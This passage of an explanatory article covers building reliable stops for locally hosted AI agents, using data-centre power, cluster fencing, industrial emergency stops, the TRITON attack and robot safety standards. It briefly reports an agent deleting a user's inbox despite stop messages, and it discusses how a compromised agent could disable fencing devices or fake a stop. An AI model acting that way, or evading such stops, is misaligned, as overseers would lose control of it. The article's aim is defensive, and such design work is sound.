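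The Virginia events strongly support the point about backup power, because thousands of megawatts of demand left the grid as the data centres switched to their own supply. A prolonged cut could still stop a site once its generators ran out of fuel, but probably only after hours or days. The operator could stop it much faster by also disconnecting the batteries and generators, so the operator's cooperation is very important.

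### The owner at the plug

An owner at home faces few of these obstacles. The same person can notice the problem, decide to act and unplug the machine, without needing a court order or having to shut down a generator. But the paper also cautions that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can respond, and this applies at home too. Axios makes a similar point about very capable systems that run across many computers, which can't be stopped by unplugging one machine.

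An owner who keeps a server in someone else's data centre has the legal right to stop it but may be hours away from the cords. They can ask for a switched outlet on each of the server's circuits and keep the outlets' login away from the agent. They should also agree with the data centre's staff in advance on who may order a disconnection by phone, how to verify the caller, and which two cords to pull.

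## Cluster fencing: proving that a machine is stopped

An owner who cuts a machine's power remotely still has to confirm that it has stopped. Companies that run large databases have long had the same problem, because starting a replacement server while the old one is still running can destroy data. They group their servers into clusters, in which one server can take over another's work. Before a takeover, the cluster's software "fences" the server suspected of having failed, which means forcing it off or cutting its access to the shared data.

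### Dead or only silent

Servers in a cluster regularly send each other short messages called heartbeats. If one server's heartbeats stop, it may have crashed or lost power. It may also be working normally but have a broken network cable, or have frozen briefly and be about to resume. The other servers can't tell which of these has happened. Red Hat's *Configure Fencing*, part of a guide to the open-source cluster manager Pacemaker, warns that an unresponsive server may still be accessing the data.

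If a second server takes over while the first is still working, both act as the main server, a condition called split-brain. The damage depends on the service. Red Hat's *Fencing*, a chapter of Pacemaker's reference manual, gives the example of two servers with the same network address, where each packet of data goes to one or the other at random. Split-brain can also corrupt a database.

Suppose servers A and B can both reach a disk that holds a shop's database, and only A is running the database when the network link between them fails. Without fencing, the failover goes like this:

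1. B stops receiving A's heartbeats and treats A as dead.
2. B opens the database files and starts accepting orders.
3. A is still running and writes to the same files. Neither server takes account of the other's changes, so they overwrite each other's work.
4. Someone has to restore the damaged database from a backup, which loses the latest orders.

With fencing, B has to stop A first:

1. B stops receiving A's heartbeats and orders a device outside A to cut A's power.
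2. B waits until the device reports that A is off.
3. B opens the database files, repairs any half-finished change as it would after an ordinary crash, and starts accepting orders.

If the report never comes, B does not start the database, and the shop stays closed until someone intervenes. Red Hat defends this choice in a footnote, arguing that if data is corrupt, "there is little point in continuing to make it available".

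Many databases keep a separate copy on each server instead of sharing a disk, and these copies can diverge. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) describes a maintenance job that cut off the company's main East Coast data centre for 43 seconds. Automatic failover software moved the main databases to the West Coast. The East Coast servers had accepted several seconds of changes that they had not yet copied west, including 954 on one busy cluster, and the West Coast servers then accepted new ones for nearly 40 minutes. Neither side had a complete record, so GitHub couldn't safely switch back. Full recovery took 24 hours and 11 minutes, partly because engineers had to restore terabytes of data from backups.

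Fencing the East Coast servers would have stopped them from accepting more changes, but it could not have saved the changes they had already accepted and not yet copied.

### Quorum: which side may act

When a network splits, the servers on each side stop receiving heartbeats from the other, so each side has reason to fence the other. Clusters settle this with quorum, the rule that only a group with more than half the votes may act. ManKier's *votequorum_overview* describes the usual software, which assigns votes to each server and enforces this rule.

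In a cluster of three machines, A, B and C, with one vote each, B and C together have two of the three votes and may fence A. A has only one vote, so it can't fence them.

A two-server cluster has no such majority, because each server has exactly half the votes. Administrators therefore use settings that let either server act alone. According to LINBIT's *Startup Behavior of a Two-node Pacemaker Cluster*, after a break in communication each server has to fence the other before doing anything else.

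### Power fencing

The most common method is to cut the server's power through its baseboard management controller (BMC) or a switched outlet. Pacemaker does this with a small driver program for each type of device:

1. Pacemaker selects a device that can stop the suspect server.
2. The driver logs in to that device from another server and sends a forced power-off.
3. The driver checks the power state until it reads "off" or the time runs out. The driver for IPMI, the older BMC protocol, allows 20 seconds by default.
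4. Pacemaker starts the lost services on another server.

The IPMI driver comes with a warning that it might report success before the server is off, and that users should choose separate "off" and "on" commands if their device supports them. The alternative is a single power-cycle command, which Red Hat does not support with most drivers because it may corrupt data. If the cycle is quick, the driver may be unable to confirm that the server was ever off.

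Red Hat also tells administrators to make the operating system ignore the power-button signal. Otherwise a fencing command may start an orderly shutdown.

For a server with two power supplies, Pacemaker turns both outlets off before it turns either back on. It counts the fencing as successful once both are off, even if the server then fails to restart. The same test works for an agent's owner, who cares more about stopping the machine than restarting it.

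### Storage fencing

Another method leaves the server running but stops it from changing the shared data. Some disks that several servers can share support persistent reservations, a feature of the SCSI storage standard that lets the disk refuse writes from particular servers. ManKier's *fence_scsi* explains how a cluster uses it:

1. Each server registers its own key, a number that identifies it, with the disk.
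2. One server places a reservation that allows only registered servers to write.
3. When a server fails, another server removes the failed server's key.
4. The disk rejects any further writes from the failed server, which needs a manual reboot before it can rejoin.

A removed server may already have sent commands that the disk has not finished. The Linux kernel document *Block layer support for Persistent Reservations* describes a form of the removal command that also cancels those commands. Reservations on Linux are supposed to survive a power cut, so switching the disk off and on should not let the server back in.

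Under this kind of reservation, the fenced server can still read the reserved disk, though stricter types block reading too. It can also send email or delete files on its internal disk. The advantage is that an administrator can examine the server while it is running.

For a locally hosted agent, the nearest equivalent is revoking its access to a mailbox or shared folder. Revoking mailbox access would have stopped further deletions from Summer Yue's inbox once it took effect.

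### The poison pill: SBD

SBD stands for STONITH Block Device. STONITH, short for "shoot the other node in the head", is an older name for fencing, and a node is a server in a cluster. SBD sends the stop order through a shared disk, so the cluster needs no remotely controlled power switch. SUSE's *Storage protection and SBD* describes the method:

1. An administrator sets aside a small area of the disk, often about a megabyte, with a message slot for each server.
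2. A program on each server constantly reads that server's slot and restarts its watchdog timer as long as the reads succeed.
3. To fence A, B writes a reset or power-off message in A's slot.
4. If A is working, the SBD program on it reads the message and obeys at once.
5. If A has hung or can't read the disk, the program stops restarting the watchdog, and the watchdog resets A.

In the last case A can't acknowledge the message, so B waits until the watchdog must have acted. For a watchdog timeout of W seconds, SUSE's rule is to wait at least 2W. Pacemaker's own limit must be at least 20% longer than B's wait, so at least 2.4W, or it may time out too soon.

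If the watchdog timeout is 15 seconds and A hangs immediately after restarting its watchdog, just as B writes the message, the reset comes 15 seconds later. The reset can come later still because disk reads take time. Debian's *SBD(8)*, the program's manual page, gives a default limit of 3 seconds for each read. A read that began just before B wrote the message could finish 3 seconds later without showing it, and A would then restart its watchdog once more.

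| Time after B writes the message | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1 second | A reads the message and resets, if it is working |
| 15 seconds | The watchdog resets A, if A hung just as B wrote the message |
| 18 seconds | The watchdog resets A, if A hung after one last slow read |
| 30 seconds | B treats A as stopped and can start the database |
| 36 seconds | Earliest time at which Pacemaker should give up on the fencing attempt |

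If B had waited only 15 seconds, in the slow-read case both servers could have been writing for 3 seconds.

The manual page recommends a longer limit for Pacemaker, at least twice B's wait, or 60 seconds here. If the limit is too short, no fencing attempt can succeed and Pacemaker keeps retrying.

A shorter watchdog timeout speeds up recovery but makes it more likely that a slow disk will reset a healthy server. A SUSE support note (2012) lists a default of 5 seconds and suggests 20 or 30, which means waits of 10, 40 and 60 seconds respectively.

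SBD can use up to three disks, and with three it can still deliver messages after one fails. It can also run without a disk, and a server that loses quorum then resets itself. SUSE warns against using diskless mode in a two-server cluster without an outside tiebreaker.

By default, a fenced server can rejoin the cluster after it restarts. A stricter setting keeps SBD from starting until an administrator clears the server's slot, so the cluster's services stay off that server. An agent's owner would want the stricter setting, but it does not block an agent that the operating system launches independently of the cluster.

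### When nobody can confirm the stop

SUSE's *Fencing and STONITH* defines fencing as a way "to bring an HA [high-availability] cluster to a known state". The state is unknown when a server might be running. Pacemaker allows no other cluster operations while it is fencing a server, so a failed fencing device can keep a healthy cluster from recovering.

A BMC is particularly likely to cause this problem because it usually shares its server's power supply. If A loses mains power, its BMC loses power too. A is off, but B can't confirm it because a dead BMC looks the same as one behind a broken network link. Red Hat therefore advises against using such a BMC as a server's only fencing device. It also advises against in-band methods, such as logging in to the server and telling it to shut down.

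A second device solves the problem if it has separate power and a separate network connection. Red Hat's example is a pair of database servers with two power supplies each. Pacemaker tries the BMC first. If that fails, it turns off the server's outlets on two power distribution units, and both units must report success. If either fails, Pacemaker goes back to the BMC and keeps trying until fencing succeeds or someone cancels the attempt. SUSE's *Configuring Node Fencing in a High Availability Cluster* (2026) recommends two or three fencing devices for critical work.

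If every fencing device fails, a person can check that the server is off and enter a command confirming this to the cluster. Red Hat warns that a mistaken confirmation leads to corrupt data. An administrator can also disable fencing. According to Red Hat, this tells the cluster to "simply pretend that failed nodes are safely powered off".

### Servers that shut each other down

When the link between two servers fails, each may fence the other at the same moment. SUSE's *Preventing a Fence Race in Split Brain* notes that this protects the data but stops every service. The usual remedy is to delay one side. If server B has to wait 10 seconds before fencing server A, while A can fence B immediately, A should survive.

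The two servers can also fence each other in a loop. Alteeve's *Fence Loop* describes how this happens when the cluster software starts automatically and the link stays broken. A fences B. B restarts, can't reach A, and fences it. A then restarts and does the same to B. A setting called "wait for all" prevents the loop by making a restarted server wait until it has contacted every other member. Red Hat's *How can I avoid fencing loops with 2 node clusters* reports that newer two-server clusters enable this setting by default, and that larger clusters don't have the problem.

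In 2012, GitHub's file servers worked in pairs, with one active server and one standby in different racks, and used Pacemaker with power fencing. According to GitHub's *Downtime last Saturday* (2012), a fault during work on network switches on 22 December blocked traffic between racks for about a minute and a half. Many servers stopped receiving heartbeats from their partners and sent fencing commands, but some of the commands never arrived because they needed the same network. When the network recovered, each server in a number of pairs treated itself as the active one, and the two shut each other down.

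Engineers then had to work out which server in each pair had been active, since it held the newest data. Central logs usually showed this, but sometimes the engineers had to start one server without its file services and read its own logs. Recovery took more than five hours. GitHub had known for some time that the servers' cluster messages depended on the shared network. It decided to suspend automatic failover before any future change to the switches.

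### What carries over to agents

Fencing places the decision to stop a machine outside that machine and does not require its cooperation. Yue's stop messages had neither advantage, because OpenClaw had to recognise them. Fencing also requires confirmation that the machine has stopped before anything resumes, which is just as useful. An owner whose agent has gone silent may want to start a second copy on another computer. If the first has only lost its chat connection, both copies could work through the same inbox or pay the same invoice. Before starting the second copy, the owner should confirm that the old machine is off or revoke its access to the accounts.

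Heartbeats, like watchdogs, don't detect an agent that does harm while the server keeps responding. Pacemaker can also fence a server that fails a health check, such as a limit on deletions. These checks normally run on the server itself, so it is better to have another machine count the deletions.

The main difference is that fencing assumes a faulty machine, not one acting against its operators. By default, any server in a Pacemaker cluster can fence any other. Quorum restrains a malfunctioning server but not an intruder with administrator rights, because a manual fencing command doesn't need quorum. SUSE warns that the cluster configuration can store the fencing devices' passwords as plain text, and Oracle's *Fencing Configuration Examples* gives a similar warning about BMC logins. An agent that took over one server could therefore shut down the others or change the password of the device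 meant to stop it.

The methods differ in how well they would work against a hostile machine:

| Method | Can software on the target disable it? | Does it work on a dead target? | How do the other machines confirm the stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-off through the BMC | Yes, if the host can reconfigure the BMC | Yes, while the BMC has power | The BMC reports the power state |
| Switched outlets | Not unless it can log in to them | Yes | The outlets report their state, and some measure the current |
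| Storage fencing | Possibly, by registering a new key | Yes, but it blocks only access to the shared disk | The disk lists the registered keys |
| SBD | Yes, by ignoring messages and restarting the watchdog | Yes, through the watchdog | They wait and assume the watchdog worked |

Switched outlets are the strongest of these methods against an intruder, and SBD is the weakest because the other servers would treat the compromised one as stopped after 30 seconds while it kept writing. An owner who borrows these methods should run the fencing software on a separate computer that can stop the agent's host. The host should not belong to the cluster or have any of the fencing passwords.

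## Industrial emergency stops and safety systems

Factories and chemical plants have some of the strictest rules for stopping equipment, because a failed stop can kill someone. An emergency stop is a device, usually a red button, that lets a person halt a machine. A safety instrumented system is a separate set of sensors, controllers and valves that automatically shuts down a process when it becomes dangerous. US policymakers have recently proposed requiring "AI kill switches", and Feldgoise and colleagues cite industrial shutdown systems as a widely used precedent. The same rules can help anyone designing a stop for an AI agent, especially if the agent controls a motor, a heater or a robot.

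### From the button to the motor

An emergency stop button has normally closed contacts, so current flows through them as long as the machine may run. On a conveyor belt with an electric motor, pressing the button works as follows:

1. The force of the hand pushes the contacts apart through a rigid part. Engineers call this direct or positive opening. A spring might be too weak to separate contacts that have stuck together, but a hand usually isn't. The button then latches in the pressed position.
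2. The button has two contacts, each in its own circuit, or channel. Both channels lose their current.
3. A safety relay monitors the channels and switches off if either one loses current. It contains two relays with their output contacts in series.
4. The safety relay's outputs remove an enabling signal from the drive, the electronic unit that feeds the motor and sets its speed.
5. The drive stops producing the current that turns the motor.

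A broken wire in either channel stops the conveyor too. A short circuit between the channels is more dangerous because it could keep current flowing in both. Many safety relays detect these short circuits by sending a different test signal through each channel.

The relays inside a safety relay have force-guided contacts. A rigid link joins all of a relay's contacts, so its normally closed contact can't close while a normally open one is welded shut. The normally closed contact is part of the reset circuit. If one output contact welds, the other relay still stops the conveyor, and the open reset circuit prevents anyone from restarting it. The failed reset reveals the fault before a second one can disable the stop. This check happens only when someone operates the stop, so a fault can go undetected for years if nobody presses the button.

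A two-channel emergency stop can still fail because both channels share one button. If the contact block comes loose from the back of the button, pressing the button may open neither contact. Some manufacturers sell contact blocks with an extra contact that stops the machine if the block comes off.

A programmable safety controller can replace the safety relay. Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards* tells designers to give the emergency stop priority over every other command and to process it in every controller cycle. It also lets them choose between automatic restart and a restart inhibit, so a wrong setting could undermine a correctly wired stop.

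### Safe torque off

Older machines cut the motor's supply with contactors. Many modern drives use a function called safe torque off instead. A typical drive powers its motor by switching six transistors on and off in a precise pattern, thousands of times a second, and the motor can't keep turning under power without that pattern. Safe torque off blocks the switching signals before they reach the transistors, usually within milliseconds, so it works even though the drive's software may still be commanding full speed. The international electrical standard for machines, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), revised its rules on control circuits to cover this function.

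Safe torque off leaves dangerous voltages inside the drive, so anyone repairing the machine must disconnect the supply separately. It also doesn't brake the motor, so while friction soon stops a conveyor, a heavy flywheel can keep turning for minutes.

### The three stop categories

The same standard, IEC 60204-1, defines three ways to stop a machine, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises. The last column of the table gives a rough equivalent of each for a computer running an agent.

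| Category | What happens to the machine | Suitable for an emergency? | Equivalent for an agent's host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses drive power immediately | Yes | Switching off the outlet |
| 1 | It comes to rest under control, then loses drive power | Yes | An orderly shutdown, then a forced power-off |
| 2 | It comes to rest under control and keeps drive power | No | Pausing the agent while the host keeps running |

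wenglor's *Stop Category* explains that category 2 is only for changes of operating mode. The machine still has the power to move, so a control fault could set it going again. A paused agent has the same weakness.

In a category 1 stop, a timer in the safety relay normally cuts the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the machine has come to rest. Similarly, an owner who gives an agent's host 30 seconds to shut down needs a timer outside the host, so that the power is cut even if the shutdown fails. An agent that is deleting files calls for a category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately, because a delay would give it time to delete more.

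### The rules of ISO 13850

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), better known as ISO 13850, covers the emergency stop as a whole. Its main rules are:

- A single human action must trigger the stop.
- The stop must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode. It must not interfere with other protection, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people.
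- The stop must stay in force until someone deliberately resets it, and no start command may work in the meantime.
- Releasing the button must not start the machine. It may only allow a separate start command to work.
- The stop must not create new hazards or need any further action from the person who pressed the button.

Resets, watchdogs and power cycles normally break the rule against automatic restarts. To follow it, an owner would set the agent to start only when a person launches it, even after someone restores the power.

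Another rule requires that the decision to press the button "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a machine should not have to wonder whether stopping it will ruin a batch. An agent's owner may well hesitate for that kind of reason, as the opening section noted. Frequent backups and saved progress would reduce the amount of work lost when the owner presses the button.

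ISO also treats the emergency stop as an addition to guards and other safeguards, never a substitute for them. For an agent, the corresponding safeguards are limits on which accounts it can use and how much it can delete. If a button does not stop every machine, the standard requires that people can tell which ones it stops. ISO began a periodic review of the standard in October 2025.

### Why process plants separate safety from control

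A chemical plant can become dangerous faster than an operator can react, and the computer that runs it may be at fault. Suppose a control system keeps the pressure in a heated tank steady by adjusting the fuel. If its pressure sensor sticks at a low reading, the system keeps adding fuel. A safety instrumented system with its own sensor, controller and fuel valve can still detect the high pressure and cut the fuel.

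IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, normally calls for separating them from the control system. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance from a UK industry group, gives the standard's reasons. Separation reduces the faults that can disable both systems at once and keeps routine changes to the control system from affecting the safety system. It also makes the safety system easier to check and harder to attack.

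Plants separate their control and safety systems to different degrees. In the strictest design, the two systems share no networks, controllers or engineering computers. Other plants add a simple data link, put both systems on one network, or run both functions in the same controller. The 61508 Association accepts that a shared controller may have advantages, but says that security risks grow with integration and that sharing a controller may require significant extra measures. Suppliers often have independent certification for all these designs, so a certificate alone does not show how separate the systems are.

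According to Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates*, the standard also lets a plant claim at most a 100-fold reduction in a risk from protective functions in its control system. Roche and Summers (2018), in *Evolutionary Themes from ISA 84 to ISA 61511*, explain that companies usually design and manage control systems less rigorously than safety systems. Relying on a deletion monitor that runs on an agent's own host calls for similar caution.

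HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, says a protective system should indicate that it has been triggered and that it has completed the necessary actions. It also says an automatic shutdown should not reset itself without good justification.

### De-energise to trip

Most plant shutdown systems de-energise to trip, like the normally open relay in the section on power cuts. A fuel valve, for example, may need air pressure to hold it open against a spring. An electrically operated pilot valve supplies the air only while it receives current. If the safety controller switches off that current, the spring closes the fuel valve. A cut wire, a failed power supply or a burst air line also closes it.

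A safety controller can apply the same principle to its own faults. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), by the industrial security company Dragos, explains that the controller's output circuits can go to a preset safe state if its main processors fail or it loses power.

Safety systems occasionally stop a plant when nothing is wrong. These false stops interrupt production, and restarting a large plant can be dangerous. Some safety controllers therefore use three processors and act on the majority, so one faulty processor can neither cause a false stop nor prevent a necessary one.

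Some protective systems can't work just by cutting power. HSE distinguishes passive actions, such as removing power, from active ones, such as injecting a chemical to halt a reaction or running emergency cooling. An active system needs power or another supply at the moment of danger, so the designer must treat that supply as part of the safety system. A computer room's emergency power-off button commonly needs such a supply too.

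### How likely one channel is to fail

Engineers rate an automatic shutdown by its average probability of failure on demand, the chance that it will not work when needed. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010) describes this as the average share of the time between tests when the system cannot act. The measure suits systems that must act no more than about once a year.

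The most important faults are dangerous undetected failures, which would prevent the stop and which nothing reveals until a test or a real emergency. Suppose they occur at a constant rate λ, and a proof test, which operates the whole system from end to end, finds and clears them every T hours. At time t after a test, the chance that a fault is present is about λt. This rises steadily from zero to λT, so its average is:

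PFD = λT/2

With one such failure per million hours and a test every year, λT is 0.000001 × 8,760, or 0.00876. The average probability of failure is half that, 0.0044, or about one failure in 230 demands.

The figure falls in proportion to the time between tests, so monthly testing would reduce it to about 0.00037. An incomplete test helps less because it misses some faults. If the yearly test finds 90% of faults and the rest stay hidden until a full overhaul after ten years, the average rises to 0.0083, almost double. An owner who checks only that a kill switch's indicator light goes out, and not that the host loses power, is running an incomplete test.

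### Two channels and common cause

If either of two channels can stop the machine, the emergency stop fails only when both channels have failed. If they fail independently, the chance that both have failed by time t is about (λt)², where λ is the failure rate of each channel. Averaged over the test interval T, this is (λT)²/3. According to Lundteigen and Rausand's *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, a fault in a single channel stays hidden for T/2 on average, while a failure of both lasts for T/3 on average. The two channels have a combined failure rate of 2λ, and after one fails, the other has about a λT/2 chance of failing before the next test. The product 2λ × λT/2 × T/3 gives the same average, (λT)²/3.

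In the example, this is 0.000026, about 170 times better than one channel. Real pairs do much worse because of common-cause failures, such as a flood, a bad batch of parts or a technician who makes the same mistake twice. The usual model assigns a share β of each channel's failures to common causes:

PFD = ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

With β at 5%, independent failures contribute 0.000023 to the probability of failure on demand, and common-cause failures contribute 0.000219. The total is 0.00024, or one failure in about 4,100 demands, and common causes account for roughly nine tenths of it. The second channel therefore makes the stop about 18 times more reliable, compared with 170 times if the two channels always failed independently.

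The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives the full formulas, which also include repair times and faults that the equipment detects itself. The results below leave those out. The last column shows the safety integrity level (SIL) on the four-step scale from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. SIL 2 covers probabilities from 0.001 up to 0.01, and SIL 3 from 0.0001 up to 0.001.

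| Arrangement | Formula | Result with β = 5% | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | λT/2 | 0.0044 | SIL 2 |
| Two channels, either can stop the machine | ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2 | 0.00024 | SIL 3 |
| Three channels, any two can stop the machine | ((1 − β)λT)² + βλT/2 | 0.00029 | SIL 3 |
| Two channels, both needed to stop the machine | λT | 0.0088 | SIL 2 |

Majority voting is popular because it avoids most false stops with little loss of reliability. Requiring two channels to agree also avoids false stops, but it makes the system twice as likely to fail to stop as one with a single channel. Requiring two people to approve every shutdown creates the same weakness.

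A SIL rating requires more than a calculated probability of failure. The standard also sets requirements for design, software and management, and the calculation must include every part from the sensor to the final valve or contactor.

The 5% share may also be too low. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations and suggested common-cause shares of 11% to 20% for different types of equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's existing handbook. With a share of 15%, the two-channel example fails about once in 1,500 demands. Results varied widely between installations, and some had no common-cause failures for certain equipment, so the new values are only a starting point. The study still supports putting more effort into keeping the channels different and less into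 adding a third identical one.

### What the calculation leaves out

Human error can easily be more common than any of these hardware failures. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the right action about once in 10 demands, or once in 100 at best. If an agent can be stopped only when its owner notices a problem and presses a button, the stop system fails at least that often, whether the hardware fails once in 230 demands or once in 4,100. Adding an automatic trigger would therefore improve reliability more than adding a second relay.

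The formulas also assume that faults occur at random. A failure rate can't describe an attacker, who can disable both channels on a single day of their choosing and leave the equipment looking healthy. Cusimano and Gale (2018) warn in *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016* that a SIL rating does not make a system immune to attack. They argue that the risk of a deliberate act can be assessed, and recommend examining possible attackers and the system's weaknesses. But they concede that no database of attack frequencies exists, so the result is a ranking of risks and can't replace λ in the formula.

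### TRITON: an attack on the safety system

In 2017, intruders installed malware in the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, which E&E News identified in 2019 as Petro Rabigh. The malware, called TRITON or TRISIS, was the first known to target a safety system. The plant's Triconex controllers, made by Schneider Electric, each had three processors that voted on every decision.

The intruders entered the company's office network through a badly configured firewall. They were there by May 2017, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), and then moved to the plant's control network. The safety controllers should have been out of reach, but *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022), a report from the US research organisation MITRE, concluded that the plant had not properly separated its safety network. In *Saudi Arabia Cyber Attacks*,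 a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Mostia (2018) also criticised the plant for using the same engineering terminals for control and safety.

A physical key switch also protected the controllers. When the switch is set to "run", a controller does not accept changes to its program, while the "program" setting lets engineers make them. Dragos reported that the switch had been left in "program" during normal operation. According to E&E News, the intruders could overwrite only controllers in that mode. The key protected the controllers well because nobody could turn it remotely, but someone at the plant had to turn it back to "run" after each legitimate change.

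On 2 June 2017, one safety controller shut down and halted the refinery. Schneider Electric's specialists tested the controller and found nothing very unusual. Idaho National Laboratory reports that they blamed a mechanical fault, and the plant restarted after a week, so the intruders kept their access for another two months. At 7:43 pm on 4 August, six controllers shut down. The plant stayed down for 10 days and lost about $938,000 in revenue.

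The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the shutdown to bugs in the malware, which caused an anomaly that several controllers detected before putting the plant in a safe state. Investigators found that the program code in the redundant processors had failed a validation check. E&E News' sources believed that the intruders had not meant to shut the plant down and wanted to keep their access for later.

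This was a lucky success for fail-safe design, since without the bugs the malware might have stayed hidden until a real emergency. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes an indictment alleging that the attackers designed the malware to make the safety system operate unsafely while appearing normal. The US government has attributed the malware to the Russian defence ministry research institute where the man charged worked. The charges remain allegations.

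Experts disagreed about how close the plant came to disaster. In December 2017, Dragos argued that an insecure safety system is not dangerous as long as it fails safe, and that causing physical damage would take detailed knowledge of the plant. The FBI later said that the malware gave its operators complete remote control of the safety system and the ability to cause deaths. Dragos was probably right about the difficulty, but it was writing soon after the discovery. It said the malware used no inherent vulnerability in the product, but later investigations found that it exploited a previously unknown flaw.

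Schneider Electric fixed the flaw in a controller version released in June 2018, but in 2022 the FBI warned that older versions were still in use. The agency advises plants to keep safety systems on isolated networks, audit the physical keys regularly and show operators an alarm whenever a controller is in "program" mode. Jeffries and colleagues also recommend protection that an intruder can't reprogram, such as mechanical pressure-relief valves, and note that safety logic built from relays carries less risk of cyberattack.

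The standards already covered part of the problem. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 required plants to assess the security of their safety systems and design them to withstand the risks found. The International Society of Automation's *Cybersecurity Related to the Functional Safety Lifecycle* (2017) gave more detailed guidance, and a new edition replaced it in 2024.

An agent's owner makes the same mistake if the host can log in to the separate computer meant to stop it and reprogram that computer. A plain safety relay with no network connection avoids this problem because it has no program to change. The June shutdown also shows that if a watchdog or relay trips and nobody can say why, the owner should investigate the cause, including possible tampering, before restarting the agent.

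### When cutting the power is unsafe

A safe state is the condition a system must be in after a stop so that the stop itself does no harm. For a computer that only handles files, the safe state is usually off. For a machine that holds something up, moves at speed or keeps a process cool, cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause an accident.

| System | What a sudden power cut can do | Safe state | What must keep working until then |
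|---|---|---|---|
| Raised load | The load falls if nothing else holds it | Load lowered, or held by a mechanical brake | The motor, until the brake holds |
| Moving vehicle | The driver or computer may lose steering or braking assistance | Stationary, away from traffic, with the parking brake on | Steering and brakes |
| Balancing robot | The robot falls over | Sitting or lying down, with its motors off | Balance sensors, control software and motors |
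| Process that needs cooling | The process may overheat | Reaction stopped and temperature stable | Cooling pumps and their power supply |

A hoist can still use a de-energise-to-trip design if it has a spring-applied brake, which needs power to release and grips when the power fails. If the motor loses torque 0.2 seconds before the brake grips, a freely falling load drops about 20 centimetres and reaches 2 metres a second. A category 1 stop prevents this drop by using the motor to hold the load until the brake is on. ISO notes that some auxiliary equipment, such as brakes and the magnets that hold a workpiece, may have to keep operating after an emergency stop.

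A vehicle needs more time to stop safely. At 30 metres a second, about the speed of motorway traffic, gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared takes 10 seconds and covers 150 metres. The steering and brakes need power throughout. A car stopped in a traffic lane is not in a safe state, so an automated vehicle may have to drive to the roadside before stopping.

To define a safe state, designers consider what would happen if power, control signals or communication were lost during each phase of operation. The safe state can differ between phases. A robot arm can usually stop safely in mid-air when its gripper is empty, but not when it is holding a pan of hot oil over someone's hand. Designers then have to specify how long the machine may take to reach the safe state, what must stay powered and how someone can confirm that the machine has reached it.

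If an agent's host controls such a machine, the machine needs its own safety controller. The controller should bring the machine to its safe state when messages from the host stop, so the owner can switch off the host without first checking what the machine is doing.

### Robots that an AI controls

A new edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, came out in 2025, the first since 2011. It states more explicitly how reliable each safety function must be and covers cyberattacks that could affect safety. It distinguishes an emergency stop, which a person triggers, from a protective stop, which can act automatically, for example when someone walks into the robot's area. After a protective stop, the motors may stay powered as long as a safety function checks that the robot stays still and cuts the power if it moves.

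These functions do not depend on how the robot chose its movement, so they can also protect people from a robot controlled by a language model. The model can propose any motion, but a separate safety controller enforces the speed limit and the stop. This works only if the model cannot access that controller's settings. The standard's better-known measures also can't detect every harmful action. A robot that slowly pours the wrong chemical into a tank may stay within all its speed and force limits, so a person or a separate monitor still has to catch the error.

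The European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation addresses autonomous mobile machines more directly. It requires that a supervisor be able to receive information from the machine remotely. The supervisor may send commands only to start or stop the machine or to move it to a safe position and state. This restriction prevents the remote link from becoming a second way to drive the machine.

Humanoid and other balancing robots are harder to stop because cutting their power makes them fall. ISO has therefore been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance. A controlled stop could have the robot sit down before its motors lose power, but this requires working software and perhaps a few seconds. If the balance software is faulty or an intruder controls it, the robot may never sit down. An independent timer can still cut the power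 after that time, but the robot may then fall, so people must stay far enough away that it won't hit them.

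## Building and testing a stop for a local agent

A smart plug can stop a desktop computer but not a robot with a battery, and an agent that sorts mail does not need a robot's safety controller. The table gives complete designs for three hosts: a desktop whose agent calls a remote model, a GPU server running downloaded model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a wheeled robot that carries boxes in a warehouse.

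| | Desktop, remote model | GPU server, downloaded weights | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Button on the desk, phone command, or a monitor that counts deletions | Staff on call, or a monitor that watches network traffic and file changes | Buttons on the robot, handheld remote, obstacle scanner, or silence from the host |
| Path | Low-voltage wire from a small separate computer | Management network | Two wired channels to a safety controller on the robot |
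| Actuator | Normally open relay that feeds the desktop's outlet | Power-off through the baseboard management controller (BMC), then both outlets | Controlled braking, then safe torque off and spring-applied brakes |
| Confirmation | Current meter on the outlet | Current on both power cords | Wheel sensors that the safety controller reads |
| Restart rule | Someone resets the relay by hand, then launches the agent | Two people approve, after an inspection from a clean disk image | Someone standing at the robot resets it, then gives a separate start command |
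| Still exposed | Deletions the mail provider has already received, submitted jobs, valid tokens | Copies of the agent and weights on other machines | Doors, lifts and other machines the agent controls, and the robot's load |

### The desktop

The small separate computer, called the stop controller, keeps the relay closed as long as the desktop is allowed to run. The owner can buy an enclosed outlet with a low-voltage control input to avoid working on mains wiring. The button on the desk breaks the circuit to the relay's coil directly, so it works even if the controller has crashed.

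If the controller crashes, it might leave its output switched on, and neither the phone command nor the monitor could then stop the desktop. A timer between the controller and the relay guards against this by opening the relay unless the controller sends a pulse every 10 seconds. But restarting the controller for an update also stops the desktop.

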